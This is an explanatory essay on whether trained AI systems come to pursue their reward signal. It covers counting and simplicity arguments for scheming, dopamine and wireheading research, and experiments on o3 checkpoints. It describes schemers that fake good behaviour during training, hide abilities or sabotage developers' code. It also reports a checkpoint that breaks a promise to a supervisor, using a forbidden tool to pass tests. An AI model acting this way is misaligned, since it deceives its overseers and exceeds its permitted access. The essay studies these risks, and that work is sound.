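| Goal | Bits to state it | Bits for its misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Calendars, with reward as a means | 17 | 0 | 17 |
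| Recorded reward until a date, then something else | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Intended outcome with 32 listed exceptions | 217 | 0 | 217 |
| Intended outcome | 17 | 204 | 221 |

If each extra bit halved the probability of a goal, a model that starts padding its code in 2031 would be $2^{171}$ times as likely as one that repairs bugs honestly, which nobody expects. Dated goals would also remain significant as a group despite their extra length. Each would be about 8.6 billion times less probable than plain reward-seeking, but combining 36,525 days with 100,000 concepts gives about 3.65 billion such goals. Together they would be about 43% as probable as plain reward-seeking.

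So something other than fit and length has to rule these goals out. Turner's point about what an update strengthens gives one reason, since no training episode took place in 2031 and so no update directly strengthened the half of the goal that applies then. Entrenchment gives another. A language model learns its concepts from human writing, in which people seldom drop one aim for an unrelated one on a fixed date, so by the time reinforcement learning begins, its concepts are more like green than grue.

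### Goals that fit by planning

Neither reason is as effective against the calendar-maker, whose goal stays the same before and after training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls such a model a *schemer*. It earns reward as part of a long-term plan to keep its goal and gain power later. (The fitness-seekers that Mallen describes want reward or influence for its own sake.)

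The schemer's behaviour fits the training episodes because in each one the schemer picks the action it expects to earn the most reward. Strictly speaking, the number of calendars over the next thousand years doesn't fit them, because nobody can check that number when an episode ends and compare it with the update. The schemer would behave the same way with almost any other long-term goal.

Training puts no direct pressure on a model to have such a goal. Carlsmith points out that no training process on Earth can penalise a model for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because no update can depend on what happens there. Training can penalise a model that gives up reward now for the sake of those galaxies, but a schemer avoids this penalty because it gives up no reward.

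Developers might encourage long-term goals indirectly, though. Suppose they want an agent that raises a company's profit over several years. They can't wait years for each reward, so they reward plans that look likely to succeed. An assessor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. Carlsmith thinks rewards based on such forecasts would make it harder to distinguish between the long-term goals a model might be learning, and so easier to instil the wrong one by accident.

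A schemer can also fit training imperfectly. Carlsmith expects it to lose some reward if it hides an ability during a test or plants a weakness in its developers' code. Only a patient schemer matches a reward-seeker in every episode, although fear of getting caught could make schemers patient.

Its motives might also make it worse at the work. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work. The other is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate the wages to animal charities, but who would find the job distressing and handle the animals more gently. If a model's skills are tied to its values in a similar way, a model that cares about the task may get more reward than one that does it as a means to something else, including a reward-seeker.

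### How many schemers are there?

Some people expect training to produce a schemer because so many goals would lead a model to scheme. A model that wants to complete the task or get reward needs a fairly specific goal, but a schemer can want nearly anything. They conclude that most of the possible models that score highly in training are schemers.

Carlsmith calls this the "strict counting argument" and hesitates to accept it, because it assumes that every individual model is equally likely. Suppose Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well still eat Mexican. Training might similarly favour one kind of model even if there are more models of another kind.

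Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, training could still easily select a non-schemer. Carlsmith supposes that there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal, and that each step of gradient descent can rule out at least half of the remaining goals. Selecting a non-schemer would then take only about 100 extra steps, and a very large training run may have more than a million. The ratio is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that something in training favors the non-schemer.

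Carlsmith is persuaded by the version called the "hazy counting argument". There are many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled.

### How much simpler can a goal be?

A related argument is that training favors simple solutions, and that schemers can have simpler goals because so many possible goals are compatible with scheming. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith considers several meanings of "simple". It could refer to the length of a program that does what the network does, but that length depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" depends on the words you start with. It could also refer to the number of parameters (weights) the network uses. Some people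 also call a goal simple just because they think it is likely, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity". Simplicity in this sense can't be a reason to think the goal is likely, because it only repeats the claim.

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. The real saving would be much smaller, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to satisfy its graders. A simpler goal would save only the extra parameters needed to pursue a concept the network already has. A 50-bit label could pick out any one of $2^{50}$ concepts. At one parameter per bit, the label would take up 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of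 the network.

Fifty bits take up negligible storage, but if each bit halves a goal's probability, they make the goal about $10^{15}$ times less likely. Whether the storage or the probability matters depends on why training would favour simplicity. A simpler goal might help only by freeing parameters that the network can use to earn more reward, in which case 50 parameters hardly matter. Or training might favour simple solutions even when they earn no more reward. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling but mentions some experimental evidence for the second.

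If training very strongly favoured simplicity, a model trained to collect gold coins might also end up with the goal "maximise hydrogen", if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this, and notes that a goal might be easier to learn if it concerns something prominent in training. But that would make the reward and the intended task easier to learn as goals too, since both are prominent in training.

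### Belrose and Pope's objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong. The network learned to add, although we would expect it to fail on new problems if we judged by counting functions.

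Ordinary training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training produces. So training doesn't pick at random from the solutions that fit.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also think appeals to simplicity add little. If we call a hypothesis simple when its description is short, and we use a language in which likely hypotheses have short descriptions, then calling a hypothesis simple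 only means that it is likely.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has an exact inner goal to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Flies look like small black dots, and in the frog's world small black dots are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at dots eats as well as one that aims at flies. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no fact about the frog's aim beyond how it behaves.

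This would also make it meaningless to ask what a model "really" pursues in episodes where the reward and the intended outcome agree. But Belrose and Pope accept that two different goals must lead to different behaviour in some possible situation. A frog that sees a black pellet still either snaps at it or doesn't, and an agent that finds a wrong weekday in its tests either writes the special case or doesn't.

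The addition example shows that training strongly favours some solutions over others that fit equally well, but it doesn't show which goals training favours. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence that it disfavours scheming, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, and a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle clue that it could escape. The same evidence counts against the dated goal and, less strongly, against a reward-seeker that repairs bugs properly until it notices a gap in the tests.

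### Later answers

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader argued that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same thing. A shorter description leaves more bits free to take any value, so more of the possible networks match it. On this view, we should count settings of the weights rather than functions. The addition result is then unsurprising, because a great many settings might produce a network that adds.

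Another participant brought up the coin game, in which moving a few of the coins taught the agent to seek them. Astronomically many bizarre rules would also have matched the altered levels, but the agent learned the obvious one. This is good evidence against goals with arbitrary exceptions. It is much weaker evidence about schemers, because these small agents were not capable of scheming.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if you choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.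 Each method treats something different as equally likely to be anywhere, so the question has no answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

Counts of goals depend on similar choices. Schemers are one kind out of three if we divide models into schemers, reward-seekers and outcome-seekers, but they could make up nearly all of the list if we use the code with 100,000 concepts.

A critic of the post argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, but it isn't hard to create a selection process that favours legs. The author still thinks that counting possible outcomes provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how developers actually train models.

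### Is the recorded reward green or grue?

The recorded reward has to pass the same tests as the other goals. In the training software's code, it is a single variable, while "a calendar library that gives the right weekdays" would take many lines to define. In English, "fix the bug" takes three words, while describing the recorded reward takes a whole clause. A language model has learned both code and English, so its concepts don't clearly favour either kind of goal.

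The task is probably the more entrenched goal. People often write about finishing a job, passing a test or pleasing a boss, and rarely about raising a number that an optimiser uses. Suppose such aims are a thousand times as common as raising the number in the text a model learned from. A code based on those frequencies would make "do the task" about 10 bits shorter than "raise the number". This is far less than the 204 bits that the task's misses add, but training doesn't select goals the way the observer in that example does, so the 10 bits could matter more than the comparison suggests.

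"Recorded reward" can also mean two things. A model's goal might be for the algorithm to read a high number, or for a high number to remain in the database forever. Both goals fit training equally well if nobody edits the database. Carlsmith warns that the permanent version would give a model a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, and that developers could encourage this version by going back to change old rewards. Anyone who expects the model to learn the short-lived version is judging that concept to be more natural, just as we do when we expect emeralds to be green.

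We therefore need a prior, meaning a view about which goals are likely before we look at the fit. Without one, we can't dismiss the dated goal or the calendar-maker, but the prior must apply to the recorded reward as well. How much the prior matters depends on which goal we compare with reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage over the intended outcome that doesn't depend on the prior whenever a model can spot a faulty test and exploit it. In the 1,000-episode example, its only advantage over "pass the tests" is that it fits the two random logging faults, which no model could exploit, so the choice between these two goals depends entirely on the prior.

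## Do humans come to want their own reward signal?

Humans are one place to look for such a prior. People also learn from rewards, and a signal in the brain drives that learning much more directly than food or friendship does. If the best-fitting target usually became the goal, we might expect people to want that signal more than anything else. Most people seem to want other things, so the human case has become the most common counterexample to the argument from fit.

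### How a light comes to predict juice

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with a learning algorithm from computer science. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired less than usual exactly when it should have arrived. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

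The algorithm, *temporal-difference learning*, estimates the total reward still to come:

$$V(t) = E\big[r(t) + \gamma\, r(t+1) + \gamma^2 r(t+2) + \dots\big]$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward at time $t$, $E$ denotes an average over what might happen, and $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. To check the estimate directly, the learner would have to wait until all the rewards had arrived. Instead, it compares each estimate with the next one:

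$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma \hat{V}(t+1) - \hat{V}(t)$$

$\hat{V}$ is the learner's current estimate of $V$, and $\delta$ is the *prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to its estimate, much as Q-learning does.

Suppose the juice is worth 1, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so we can keep the estimate just before it at zero. In the first trial, the learner doesn't yet expect juice after the light, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. The estimate for the light rises to 0.5. In the second trial, the expected reward jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the light comes on, which is an error of 0.5. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the estimate for the light rises to 0.75.

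| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 11, without juice | 0.999 | −0.999 |

The burst moves from the juice to the light, and a missing drop of juice produces a dip, as in the monkeys.

The formula also explains *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and the error is close to zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that other researchers later stimulated rats' dopamine neurons during such a task, and the rats did learn about the second cue. This is good evidence that dopamine helps cause learning rather than merely accompanying it.

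### From nutrition to synapses

An animal needs nutrients. Food usually contains them, and taste usually indicates food. The difference between the taste and what the animal expected sets off the dopamine signal, which changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. Nutrition corresponds to the intended outcome in the calendar task, taste to the grader's verdict, and the change in synapses to the weight update, though the comparison is loose because nobody designed the process in animals.

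The links between nutrition and dopamine can fail, just as tests and reviewers can. A sweetener without calories tastes good and can strengthen the habit of eating it. Cocaine can strengthen a habit without any food, because it prolongs dopamine's effect on the neurons that receive it. In both cases, the learning matches the dopamine signal rather than nutrition.

The body corrects some of these errors. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes a pathway that releases dopamine in the left amygdala in the minute after eating, once the gut has sent a signal to the brain. It helps the brain connect a flavour with the nutrients that follow it. Learning therefore tracks nutrition more closely than it would if it depended on taste alone.

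The dopamine signal is also closer to GRPO's advantage than to the recorded reward, since it measures reward against an expectation. A person who wanted these prediction errors for their own sake would have a reason to forget about payday so that the money surprised them every month, but hardly anyone wants to do that.

### Does dopamine match everything the brain learns?

Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also think the field is probably moving towards a new account that will either considerably improve the temporal-difference model or replace it.

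The timing of rewards poses a difficulty for standard models, in which each pairing of a cue with a reward teaches a certain amount. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to associate a short tone with sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only 8.8, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the mice that waited longer. Under standard models, 94 pairings should teach more than nine. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward makes the brain look back at what came before it.

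That dispute continues. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports work from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard that supports the older account. When the researchers stimulated certain neurons in the striatum, a region involved in reward learning, dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet. The delayed dip in effect subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, roughly as the formula does. The circuit worked this way even in untrained mice. But Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival model, said the results did not completely rule it out, and Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on dopamine.

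A more important difficulty for the argument from fit is that dopamine also signals things other than reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats first learned which neutral cues went together, with no reward involved. Dopamine release tracked their errors in predicting those cues, as well as their later errors in predicting reward. Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior* describes another dopamine signal in mice, separate from the response to reward, that rises as the animal moves towards its goal and falls as it moves away.

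The brain may have no single number that fits all its learning the way the recorded reward fits every training episode. A signal that carried only reward would miss what the rats learned about neutral cues. The argument from human motives usually assumes that such a signal fits all of a person's learning, which may well be false. The signal is still causally closer to the changes in the brain than a meal or a friend is, and that is enough to support a weaker version of the argument.

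### What people want instead

In that weaker version, dopamine is a better match than food, friendship or a child's welfare for much of what the brain reinforces. Many adults know that dopamine exists and roughly what it does, yet they still want dinner, company and a good life for their children. Few parents would accept a pill that made them feel their children were thriving if it left the children miserable. A learner can therefore know about a signal closely tied to its reinforcement and still care about something less closely tied to it.

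Turner's point about what an update strengthens would explain this. The thoughts that lead someone to a pizza after work are mostly about hunger, friends and where to eat, so the taste reinforces those thoughts. Turner accepts that some people value reward itself strongly and many value it weakly. Cases where an animal or a person can access the signal directly show most clearly how far that desire can go.

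### Rats that could stimulate their own brains

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (1954), Olds and Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the researchers concluded that the stimulation was itself rewarding because it was the only thing the rats got for pressing, and the rats pressed about as often as they would have for natural rewards.

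Olds later described a box in which the rat was likely to step on the pedal by accident. When the pedal delivered no stimulation, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When it did deliver stimulation, they stepped on it 200 or more times in the first hour. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Schultz and colleagues add that rats often choose this kind of stimulation over food and sex.

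These experiments show how strongly a learner can pursue stimulation near its learning signal once it has tried it. But the rats did not need to know they had a reward signal. They pressed a lever, received the current, and then pressed more often, which Turner's account also predicts. A planner that already wanted its reward signal would look for the lever before it had ever felt the current. The rats found theirs by accident, so the experiments don't show whether ordinary learning about food had already made them want their reward signal.

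The same rats might have behaved differently if they had been given other choices. In 2007 Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the saccharin. Rats do not always prefer the more direct route to the dopamine system, even when the alternative is only a sweet taste without calories.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that dopamine has more to do with *wanting*, the drive to get something, than with *liking*, the pleasure of having it. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, so researchers can measure liking without relying on whether the rat goes and gets the sugar. The central finding is that hungry rats with disrupted dopamine still responded with pleasure to sweet food in their mouths but would no longer work for it (Moran, 2026, *When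 scientists disrupted dopamine in hungry rats, the animals still showed pleasure*).

If Berridge and Robinson are right, "people want their reward signal" could mean that they want either pleasure or dopamine activity. Dopamine could strongly drive a person who neither enjoys the result nor wishes to be driven. Researchers have observed something close to this in people with electrodes in their brains. In 1972 Robert Heath's team reported on a man who pressed a button to stimulate his own brain more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected it. Heath's team described him as euphoric, but Berridge has questioned whether the pressing shows pleasure rather than wanting.

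Portenoy and colleagues published a case in 1986 that is even closer to the scenarios in earlier sections. A woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the device back. The stimulation had gained great power over her behaviour without replacing her other goals, since she still tried to stop herself from pursuing it.

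In a survey of Americans that Anthony, Warner and Kessler published in 1994, about 17% of those who had ever used cocaine had at some point become dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin and 32% for tobacco. These drugs affect the dopamine system more directly than food does, but most people who had tried them did not become dependent. The survey can't show what would happen if the drugs were free, legal and always at hand, and many of these people may have tried a drug only once or twice. A dependence rate of one in six would also be alarming among AI systems that had discovered how to change their own rewards.

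Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory that would explain why desire for a drug can keep growing when desire for food does not. Once a person knows what a meal is like, eating it produces almost no prediction error, so the desire for it stops growing. If a drug adds an error of 0.2 that no expectation can cancel, and the learning rate is 0.5, every dose raises the drug's estimated value by at least 0.1, without limit. They note that researchers dispute whether addiction works this way.

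### Would people enter the experience machine?

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making friends. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to spend our lives in it, because we want to do things and not only have the experience of doing them.

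Surveys support him on the original question. In one that Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84% of participants preferred reality. But some may have chosen it only because they were reluctant to give up the lives they had. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives.

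| What participants learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were rich artists living in Monaco | 50% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |

Weijers tried to entirely remove the influence of attachment to a familiar life. He asked participants to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine and half outside it, and just over half recommended the machine.

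Much of the original refusal therefore seems to have come from attachment to the status quo. But someone who cared only about pleasant experiences would choose the machine in every version, and about half of De Brigard's participants would have left it for a real life they knew nothing about. So pleasure matters a great deal to many people, but many of them also care about other things.

The machine offers pleasure rather than a high dopamine signal, and Berridge and Robinson's work suggests that the two differ. People are also only saying what they would do in an imaginary choice. And their refusals could be clumsy reward-seeking. People may estimate future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes, and the thought of abandoning their family may be so unpleasant that it outweighs years of imagined happiness. A more careful planner might then accept the machine. But even in that case, people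 choose by learned estimates of what is good, and those estimates can rank a family above the reward that the machine would actually deliver.

### Reward as evidence of something else

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in the philosophy talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives an account on which wanting the signal would be irrational. In standard theory, reward updates the learner's estimates and is also what the learner tries to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, reward signals update the estimates by providing evidence about a hidden quantity called *basic value*, and the mind tries to obtain basic value rather than the signals.

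On this account, the brain uses reward to estimate value much as it uses light to estimate distance. Light from a distant tree produces a signal in the retina, from which the brain estimates how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. Stimulating one's own reward circuit would be like creating an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know where it comes from. Reflection can also correct an estimate without any new reward signal, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

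Basic value doesn't have to exist outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man named Kurt who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing in the world is holy.

De Font-Reaulx also shows when ordinary temporal-difference learning would find the hidden quantity. The signal can be noisy, but its average has to equal the basic value of each step. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2, and the signal is 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. The estimate then settles around 0.2. But if sugar always produces a signal of 1, the estimate goes to 1 and stays there, however many doughnuts the person eats. We saw the same difference between random and systematic errors in test suites and human raters.

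Cohen's idealised agent also treats reward as evidence of what it should pursue, but it ends up protecting the camera. De Font-Reaulx's agent assumes from the start that the signal is about something else, while Cohen's gives serious weight to the hypothesis that the signal itself is what it should pursue. If people resemble de Font-Reaulx's agent, some innate bias probably makes them so, and a trained network would need a similar bias from its developers or its earlier training. De Font-Reaulx's talk explains how a mind could work this way but gives no experimental evidence that human minds do.

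### How typical is the human brain?

Christiano considers the human analogy fairly weak evidence about trained models. Gradient descent searches for policies that get a lot of reward, whereas much else goes on in brains and has a massive effect on what people pursue. He doubts that reward learning alone could explain the details of how people fear death or want their children to succeed. If evolution built part of a parent's love directly into the brain, that part never competed with dopamine as a goal to be learned from reward, so the fact that parents still have it is weak evidence about which goals reward would teach.

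Byrnes gives reward a larger role. He thinks the brain's reward function, which responds to hunger, sex, friendship and much else, has an outsized influence on people's goals, though not the only one. He would soften Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximise reward" to "it won't necessarily". In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he describes the brain as a planner with a little demon in its head. The planner understands the world and acts on its desires. Whenever a reward differs from what the planner expected, the demon, which understands nothing, changes how desirable the planner finds whatever it is thinking about.

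Byrnes expects such a system to develop a weak desire for its own reward, one that competes with other desires, more readily than a desire that excludes everything else. He gives three reasons why the signal may get little credit:

- The demon may mostly credit thoughts that come just before the surprise, and the reward signal itself arrives too late.
- The first concept that predicts a reward tends to keep the credit. A child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that certain signals in the brain are present whenever candy is. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no error and the demon has nothing to edit.
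- The brain may have a bias towards crediting simple features of what it senses, such as sweetness, over abstract ideas about neurons.

The second reason is again blocking, which depends on the learning algorithm. If candy already has an estimated value of 1 and the reward is 1, the prediction error is zero, so the idea of a brain signal gains no value. The basic policy-gradient rule doesn't subtract a prediction, so the trash-collecting agent's faint thought of reward would gain strength even if the sight of trash already predicted the reward. Training that subtracts an average or predicted reward is somewhat closer to the brain, but it adjusts the whole network at once, and its code doesn't separate a planner's desires from the rest of the network.

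Humans and AIs also differ in what they experience while learning. Hardly any child receives direct brain stimulation, so children's desires form around food and people. A coding agent may discover early in training that it can pass a weak test by writing a special case, which would be like giving a child access to brain stimulation as well as candy.

The human case refutes the claim that the signal nearest to learning must become the learner's goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often that signal becomes the goal. All eight billion people have nearly the same reward circuits and the same learning algorithm, so they are closer to eight billion copies of one trained network than to eight billion independent training runs. The sixth step of the argument from fit, that better fit favors a goal, also applies only when other things are equal, and very few other things are equal between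 a brain and a language model.

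## What have experiments on trained language models found?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught copies of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, different things about what earns reward, then checked whether the copies acted differently. Most of the team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and the rest work at OpenAI. They studied four *checkpoints*, versions of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the released o3.

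### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A Python programmer can build a list with a for-loop or with a *list comprehension*, which does the same job in one line. Suppose a model believes that its grader scores comprehensions higher but that users prefer loops. A reward-seeker should write comprehensions, and a model that wants to please users should write loops.

The simplest way to give a model these beliefs would be to state them in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the prompt or may realise it is being tested. In one transcript, a model said it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. In another, a model treated the stated grader preference as a trap.

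Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers as if some claim were true, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what graders reward but never show an AI acting on it, because a model trained on such examples might just imitate them.

Teaching a model about one party at a time did not work, because the model could infer what another party wanted. The researchers had trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read that European law required comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law, and wrote them. Similarly, a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that graders like them might have inferred that users like them too.

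To rule this out, the documents put the grader in conflict with another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads 4,600 documents about each party, about 20 million tokens in total. The *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that contain the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is +40 percentage points and the model sides with the grader. If it sided with the other party to the same degree, the gap would be −40. A model that ignored both would have a gap of zero, even if reading so much about comprehensions made both copies use them more often.

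For most comparisons, the researchers convert each share $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$, before subtracting. This adjusts for the limited room a feature has to increase when it already appears in 90% of programs. An increase from 50% to 59% counts as 0.36 on this scale, and one from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40.

### The gap during o3's training

The researchers set the grader against the worldwide community of people who write code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that served as a control. They also set these three against one another. Besides loops and comprehensions, they tested single against double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. With six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, they trained 36 models for each checkpoint, or 144 altogether.

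Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly later in training. The researchers calculated the probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first, given the programs they had sampled:

| Pair | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
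| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and European law | 0.835 |

The gap between users and European law probably grew too, but it changed much less than the gaps that involved the grader.

These probabilities account for the limited number of programs, but not for variation between training runs. Each figure comes from a single round of document training, and the whole trend comes from one reinforcement learning run. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the share of comprehensions varied by only 4 to 6 points. But any two of the five document collections shared more than 80% of their documents, so results from entirely separate collections would probably vary more.

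The rise was clearest on short programming problems. On a set of longer exercises, the probabilities for the three grader pairs were only 0.60 to 0.81. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect the models may recall the documents less often in some settings.

The later checkpoints may just have been better at using what they had read, rather than caring more about the grader. They mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, even when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. To test this, Højmark and colleagues looked only at programs where the model had correctly recalled a preference. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pair. However, on 10 of the 14 tasks this filter left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's programs,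 so the comparison rests on few examples.

It is also possible that a model which learns more about software comes to connect code more closely with graders than with users or executives. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but have not done so. If the later checkpoints followed the style guide rather than the grader, the trend would come from programming knowledge rather than from reward.

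### Would the model keep a promise?

Few people care whether a program uses single or double quotes, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the same two preferences with the grader and the leadership swapped.

They then gave each copy a coding task that required a certain editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, the copy first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

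| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, as we would expect if the model already assumed this. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made a large difference, even though the leadership, according to the same documents, wanted the task finished.

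Training on either set of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about promises made honesty more prominent in general. This is a good reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a serious failure. It then reasoned that honestly giving up would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and broke it. A second experiment, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

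These results separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want, but they don't show why the model cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model a reward-seeker whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal, so Carlsmith's schemer would also count. Their definition also covers approval from monitors that watch a model after training, which may have no effect on its weights.

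### Checking the method on models with known habits

A large grader gap is useful evidence only if the method can also produce a different result. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, when pleasing the grader conflicted with pleasing users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points.

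The results for the version trained to please users were less convincing. On three of the four kinds of task, it still slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified model had also favoured the grader, and the training shifted it towards users, so the method detected the direction of the change. But someone who knew nothing about this model's training might have drawn the wrong conclusion about whom it mainly aimed to please.

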